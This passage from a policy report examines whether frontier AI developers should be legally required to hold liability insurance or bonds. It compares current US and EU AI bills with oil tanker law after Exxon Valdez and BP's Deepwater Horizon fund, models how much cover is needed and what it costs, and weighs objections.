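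Refusing cover would be a much stronger threat than charging more for it if the law barred developers from training or releasing models without it. A month's refusal would cost the developer in the example the $570m. But a mutual would give part of that power to the developer's competitors, who would gain from the delay. Trout notes that no single member would control the board and that the mutual couldn't arbitrarily exclude a developer. A board of rivals could still find a plausible safety reason to delay a competitor's best model.

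Price would affect small developers most. The same $60m bond would take 30% of the revenue of a company that makes $200m. A requirement that ignored size could drive small companies out of the market while barely affecting the ones that train the most capable models.

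## How developers could be required to hold cover

A financial responsibility requirement is a legal duty to prove, before starting an activity, that one could pay for the harm it might cause. Most countries impose one on drivers, and US law imposes one on the owners of nuclear plants and oil tankers. The main AI laws in the United States and the European Union do not impose one on frontier developers, and neither do the best-known bills.

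### Current laws and bills

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff note that it doesn't focus on making developers liable for harm, unlike SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Illinois's SB 315, modelled largely on SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, adds yearly outside audits but gives victims no new right to sue. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

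A legislature could require proof of cover as part of the disclosure statement in Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The bill's engrossed text (the version sent to the second chamber) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. But the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, while $1bn of cover would cost at least $100m a year, so a developer that cared only about money would pay the penalty. New York put its AI oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises insurers and could judge whether a policy is sound.

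The EU's AI Act requires liability insurance from the outside bodies that certify high-risk systems, but not from the developers. The revised Product Liability Directive doesn't require any insurance. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, but the European Commission left it out of the AI Liability Directive it proposed in 2022. *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023) proposed that the directive impose strict liability on providers of general-purpose AI, including open-source systems. The Commission withdrew the directive in 2025.

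The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require audits, incident reports and, for the largest developers, continuing assessment by licensed outside evaluators. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists no duty to hold cover. Members introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Anthropic has also shown lawmakers a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describe the draft and mention testing, outside evaluation and incident reports, but not insurance.

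Other federal drafts would make it easier to hold developers liable, though wider liability doesn't help victims if the developer can't pay. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that includes strict liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House Democrat's draft to help people sue developers. Senators have also debated a duty to take reasonable precautions, but it is unlikely to become law, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

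The Future of Life Institute's model bill for US states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. If several developers had helped to build the model, a victim could collect the whole sum from any of them. But this bill, too, is weaker because it does not require developers to hold even partial cover, although the institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), warns of harm too large for any insurer to absorb.

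The model bill could also make cover harder to buy. It voids any contract that requires "a person other than a frontier AI developer" to indemnify a developer for liability under the Act. The clause is meant to stop developers from passing their liability to smaller businesses, but read literally, it also voids liability insurance, because an insurer is not a frontier AI developer. A state that wanted developers to carry insurance would need to add an exception for it.

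Illinois's SB 3444, which Cutinello, reporting for The Daily Line, describes as an initiative of OpenAI, would have moved in the opposite direction. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol, would be liable for critical harms only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Such a developer could therefore cause $1bn of damage through negligence and pay nothing. Unlike the nuclear industry's legal protection, the bill's protection did not come with compulsory cover. The Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

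| Measure | Status | Duty on developers to hold cover |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Enacted | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, in force from January 2027 | None |
| EU AI Act and Product Liability Directive | Enacted | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed, in committee | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Anthropic's federal bill | Private draft | None reported |
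| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Model text | None |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Stalled | None |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | None |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | None |

### Oil tankers after Exxon Valdez

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon spent about $2.1bn on the clean-up and agreed to pay governments another $900m for damage to nature. Exxon could afford this, but many other tankers belonged to companies that owned only one ship. Federal water pollution law at the time generally limited a tanker owner's clean-up liability to $150 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's volume), or about $14m for a ship the size of the Exxon Valdez.

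Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which made owners and operators strictly liable for clean-up costs and damages and raised the limit for large tankers to $1,200 per gross ton, with a minimum of $10m. The limit doesn't apply if the spill results from gross negligence or from breaking a federal safety rule. Section 1016 requires owners and operators of most ships over 300 gross tons to prove they could pay up to the limit. They can use insurance, a surety bond, a guarantee, a letter of credit or their own finances. An owner with several ships needs cover only for the one with the highest limit.

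The Coast Guard checks the proof and issues a certificate. It can turn away or detain a ship without a certificate, and the government can seize any such ship it finds in US waters. Victims can claim directly from the insurer or other guarantor, even if the owner is bankrupt. The guarantor can't refuse to pay on the grounds that the owner broke the terms of the policy, for example by missing a premium, but it can refuse if the owner caused the spill through wilful misconduct.

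Shipowners' mutual insurers, which covered most of the world's tankers, refused to issue guarantees on these terms. The industry warned that oil shipments to the United States might stop when the rules took effect for tankers at the end of 1994. But new specialist companies sold the guarantees, and shipments continued. This is the best evidence that a mandate can create a market even when existing insurers don't want to serve it. However, AI insurers lack the decades of claims records and the legal limits on losses that tanker insurers had.

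The liability limits left others to pay much of the cost of the worst spills. In 2004 the tanker Athos I hit an abandoned anchor in the Delaware River. The owner's liability was limited to $45m, and a federal trust fund paid another $88m. A tax on oil finances the fund, so the whole industry helps to pay for spills that cost more than a ship's cover. At the original rate, a ship as big as the Exxon Valdez needed only about $114m of cover, roughly 5% of what Exxon spent on the clean-up. Congress and the Coast Guard have since raised the rate, which reached $2,500 per ton for large double-hulled tankers in 2023.

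The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2007 that about 51 oil spills from ships since 1990 had cost more than $1m each. The responsible parties paid 72% to 78% of the total, and the federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund paid the rest. Tankers also spilled much less oil after 1990, but the Oil Pollution Act of that year required double hulls as well as setting the financial rules, so the financial rules alone don't explain the drop.

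### Whom to cover and for how much

AI laws usually define whom they cover by computing power, revenue or spending. A laboratory that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and spends $2bn a year on research, but has no revenue yet, would escape SB 315's duties for large developers, which start at $500m of yearly revenue. It would also fall outside the upper tiers of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which require both revenue and spending. Anthropic's policy framework would include it, because spending more than $1bn a year is enough.

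Exempting companies without revenue may be reasonable in a transparency law, but in a duty to hold cover it exempts some of the companies least able to pay. A threshold based on computing power or spending suits this duty better. The duty also has to begin before training rather than at release, since the incidents of 2026 happened during internal tests and research.

The simplest rule for the amount is a fixed sum, such as $1bn for every covered developer. Everyone can check it, but it ignores both the risk and the developer's own resources. A more precise rule would set

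required cover = modelled loss at a high percentile − assets available to pay,

with a minimum of zero. EU insurance rules use a similar standard, under which an insurer has to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, the 99.5th percentile.

Suppose modellers estimate that a developer has a 2% yearly chance of causing more than $1bn of harm, a 0.5% chance of more than $10bn and a 0.1% chance of more than $100bn. The table shows how much cover the rule would require from developers that pose this risk but have different assets.

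| Percentile | Modelled loss | Cover if $60bn is available | Cover if $8bn is available | Cover if $0.5bn is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98th | $1bn | None | None | $0.5bn |
| 99.5th | $10bn | None | $2bn | $9.5bn |
| 99.9th | $100bn | $40bn | $92bn | $99.5bn |

The rule requires developers to hold cover if they couldn't otherwise pay, in line with Shavell's model. But the amount required depends on the chance of very large losses, which is the part of the risk that modellers know least about. If the chance of a loss above $100bn were 0.5% rather than 0.1%, the required cover at the 99.5th percentile would rise by $90bn for the two poorer developers.

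The definition of available assets matters just as much. If the rule subtracts only the computing bills due within a year from Anthropic's $211bn of cash and short-term investments, about $141bn is left, and the company would need no outside cover at any percentile in the table. If the rule subtracts all $895bn of the company's purchase and lease commitments, nothing is left. A regulator could avoid this argument by counting only assets that the developer has pledged to victims.

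Under a cruder rule, the required cover would rise with the computing power used to train a model, as it rises with a ship's size under tanker law. A ship's tonnage limits how much oil it can spill, but computing power is only loosely related to the harm a model can do. Better training methods also produce the same abilities with less computing power, so a fixed rate would gradually require less cover for equally dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it, and officials running a mandate based on computing power would need authority to do both.

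A legislature could start by requiring a fixed minimum amount of cover that the market can supply, and increase it as models of the losses improve. A rule that sets the minimum at a percentile of estimated losses is not ready to use, because modellers have no agreed way to estimate them.

### What counts, who checks and what happens when cover lapses

An instrument should count toward the requirement only if it provides money for victims after the developer has failed. Liability insurance, a catastrophe bond, a letter of credit and a trust fund can all do this, but a write-down security can't because it brings in no new cash. A captive insurer should count only if it holds enough money beyond the developer's control. Membership of an industry mutual should count only to the extent that the mutual could pay if several members had claims at once.

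A regulator could give partial credit for bonds with narrow triggers. A $500m bond that would pay after 70% of harmful incidents might count as $350m of cover. This would reduce the incentive to write narrow triggers, although the regulator would have to estimate the percentage.

Under a proposal from the Institute for Law & AI, developers, users and the companies between them would still have wide freedom to agree who bears their own losses. They could not do this for harm to outsiders, who have no contract with the developer. Requiring cover only for harm to outsiders would make it cheaper.

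The Coast Guard can certify a tanker's finances without judging how likely the ship is to sink, because its tonnage determines the required cover. A fixed sum for AI would similarly let a financial regulator check the policy while technical evaluators separately inspect the model. Under a percentile rule, the evaluators' findings would determine the amount, so evaluators would need access to internal models and independence from both the developer and its insurer. SB 315 bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer, and the FRONTIER Act would license evaluators, but neither requires them to estimate losses in dollars.

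If a developer's cover lapsed, a regulator could immediately stop new training runs and releases but let existing services continue for a few months, with temporary cover bought at the developer's expense. A ship without an insurance certificate can stay out of port, but hospitals may depend on an AI service. Insurers would have to give notice before cancelling and still pay for harm that began before the cancellation.

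### What $1bn of cover would cost

At the estimated coupon of 10% to 14%, $1bn of cover costs $100m to $140m a year. The burden depends almost entirely on the developer's size.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026 | $68bn | 0.15% to 0.21% |
| At the FRONTIER Act's very large threshold | $1.67bn | 6% to 8.4% |
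| At Illinois's large threshold | $500m | 20% to 28% |
| Hypothetical small developer | $200m | 50% to 70% |
| At the FRONTIER Act's large threshold | $16.7m | 600% to 840% |

The FRONTIER Act counts revenue over three years, so its thresholds of $5bn and $50m are divided by three here. A company at the lower threshold must also have spent at least $1bn on AI in those three years. Its investors could therefore afford a year of cover, but the cover would cost 30% to 42% of the company's average annual AI spending.

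The smaller developers might pay a lower rate if investors thought their models less dangerous, or a higher one because a company at risk of failing has less to lose from an accident.

### BP's $20bn fund

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and oil flowed from BP's well for 87 days. The Oil Pollution Act required offshore operators to prove they could pay $35m, or up to $150m if regulators judged the risk justified it. The act made BP pay the whole clean-up bill but limited its liability for other damages to $75m, unless there was gross negligence or a breach of federal safety rules.

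BP said it would not rely on the limit. On 16 June 2010, after a meeting at the White House, it agreed to put $20bn into a trust for claims. It would pay $3bn in the third quarter, $2bn in the fourth and then $1.25bn a quarter, and it pledged US assets as security until it had paid the full amount. No statute required the fund, so its legal basis was BP's agreement. The government had strong bargaining power because it was investigating BP and controlled permits for drilling in the Gulf.

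Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who had run the compensation fund for victims of the 11 September attacks, took over BP's claims process that August. In about 18 months his office paid more than $6.2bn to over 220,000 people and businesses. Claimants could receive emergency payments without giving up their right to sue, but had to give it up for most final payments. Auditors later found that the office had wrongly rejected or underpaid about 7,300 claims, and those claimants received another $64m. A court-supervised settlement programme replaced Feinberg's office in 2012.

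BP's $20bn fund paid people far sooner than lawsuits would have, and it was more than 130 times the most that regulators could have required in advance. It worked because BP was rich and its other oil fields kept producing. BP suspended its dividend and sold tens of billions of dollars of assets, and it eventually put the total cost of the oil spill at about $65bn. A company with only one rig could have promised the same $20bn but paid almost none of it.

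Even with a high share price, a frontier developer may be less able than BP was to fill a trust from future revenue. BP's other fields kept producing oil after the accident, but if a developer's main model has a flaw, its other products may be affected because they depend on the same model. An order to suspend that model would stop much of the revenue meant for the trust.

### Duties after an incident

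Requiring cover only after an incident costs careful developers nothing in ordinary years and lets a regulator use facts about the actual failure. But it can't compensate victims of a developer that has already run out of money, so it can supplement cover held in advance but not replace it.

The law could require a developer to replace cover that it had used. Suppose an incident uses $600m of a $1bn bond, and investors then raise their estimate of the expected loss from 2% to 6% a year. Under AI Frontiers' formula, with the same risk multiples, the coupon would rise from 10–14% to 30–42%. Replacing the $600m would cost $180m to $252m a year. If the regulator also doubled the required amount to $2bn, the developer would need $1.6bn of new cover, which would cost $480m to $672m a year.

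After an incident, investors would have good reasons to charge more for cover. The incident would show that the developer's safeguards can fail, and the cause may still be unknown. Insurers may have lost capital to the same event, and lawsuits could add claims for years. Other developers would probably want cover at the same time, especially if their models had similar flaws. AI insurers could also refuse to sell cover at any price, as many did for terrorism after September 2001.

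Developers could reduce this problem by arranging replacement cover in advance. Reinsurance contracts often contain a reinstatement clause, which restores the cover after a loss for a premium agreed at the start. A developer could sell a second bond that pays only after the first is used up. Investors would want compensation for locking up another $1bn, even though the chance of needing it is small. The law could instead give developers a year to rebuild their cover, while the government sells them temporary cover at a high price.

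An escrow fund like the one BP set up after the Deepwater Horizon spill suits a developer that still has cash after an incident. The regulator could set the first payment from a preliminary estimate of the harm, require more as claims arrived and return any surplus. The developer would have to transfer the money to an independent trustee. The statute would need to protect transfers made shortly before bankruptcy, which might otherwise be challenged.

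A regulator could also make cover a condition of resuming work after a suspension. In June 2026 Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Cover would be a poor condition for lifting an order, because insurance doesn't make a dangerous model safe and the secretary would have to lift the order once the danger had passed.

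The US government faced a similar choice after Deepwater Horizon. It stopped deepwater drilling in May 2010 and lifted the ban in October, but it issued no new permits for the banned kind of well until February 2011, after the operator showed that it could contain a blowout and so reduce future harm. For AI, a regulator could require a fix and an independent test before work resumed, and give the developer longer to buy new cover. If the regulator required cover first and no insurer would sell it, the insurers' refusal would shut the developer down even though nobody had decided that its models were too dangerous.

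### Objections to a mandate

The costs above support the objection that a mandate would protect the largest companies from competition. In a statement from Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, made a related argument for limiting that bill to "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. Exempting small companies helps competition but leaves the people they harm without cover. A shared fund like the one for oil spills is a better answer. Small developers could hold less cover of their own, and the fund, financed by a charge on all developers' computing, would pay for harm above that amount. Larger companies would be subsidising the smaller ones' risks, so small developers would still need to meet basic safety standards.

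A requirement to hold cover is harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developer may earn nothing from them and can't see how people use them. The Future of Life Institute would hold a developer strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm during the five years after release. At 10% to 14% a year, $1bn of cover for those five years would cost $500m to $700m. The developer would have to pay for all five years before release, because nobody can recall the model if the cover lapses.

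This requirement would effectively ban all but the richest developers from publishing dangerous models, as supporters of open models would point out. But without it, strangers would bear the harm that a developer can't pay for. The case for an exemption is much stronger when outside tests show that a model adds little to what people can already do with existing tools.

Developers might also move abroad. The tanker rules addressed this by covering foreign ships that used US ports, and an AI mandate could similarly cover anyone who sells access in the US. The AI LEAD Act, a liability bill introduced in the US Senate, would require foreign AI providers to register. Such rules give the government influence over companies that want American customers, but do little about a foreign group that posts a free model online and has no American assets. If a mandate led to more models being released this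 way, it could make victims worse off.

Compulsory cover can also affect how claimants, courts and legislatures behave, as well as defendants. The memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* draws this point from a 2003 paper on liability insurance by Christopher Parsons. For instance, lawyers may bring more claims when they know a policy will pay, and judges may find liability more readily. Insurers would then raise prices. The memo argues that risk-based pricing, cost-sharing and oversight reduce these effects, and that insurance still improves incentives for thinly capitalised developers. It accepts that harm too large for any policy to cover, shocks that hit many developers at once and sudden changes in the law remain problems.

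A mandate would also give insurers, and any government that can influence them, power over who may develop AI. In 2012, according to CSIS, the United States and its European allies kept most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian crude oil by cutting off their insurance. A government could use the same method against a developer it disliked. A right for developers to appeal an insurer's refusal, and a public insurer of last resort, would limit that danger.

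The Common Dreams article argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds only work if someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which no one could do after a catastrophe. It calls for Congress to start by requiring a federal licence, with outside evaluation before deployment and a legal power to halt training. The licence would also require insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms". Stetler instead proposes compulsory insurance as a way to avoid licensing, because licensing would depend on officials predicting which models are dangerous.

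Replacing officials with insurers doesn't remove Stetler's difficulty, because insurers would have to make much the same predictions. It would make insurers bear the cost of a wrong prediction, which gives them a reason to be careful, but that reason weakens for harm far above the policy limit. The richest developers could also meet almost any cover requirement from their own cash and carry on. For harm on that scale, only a power to refuse permission could stop them in advance.
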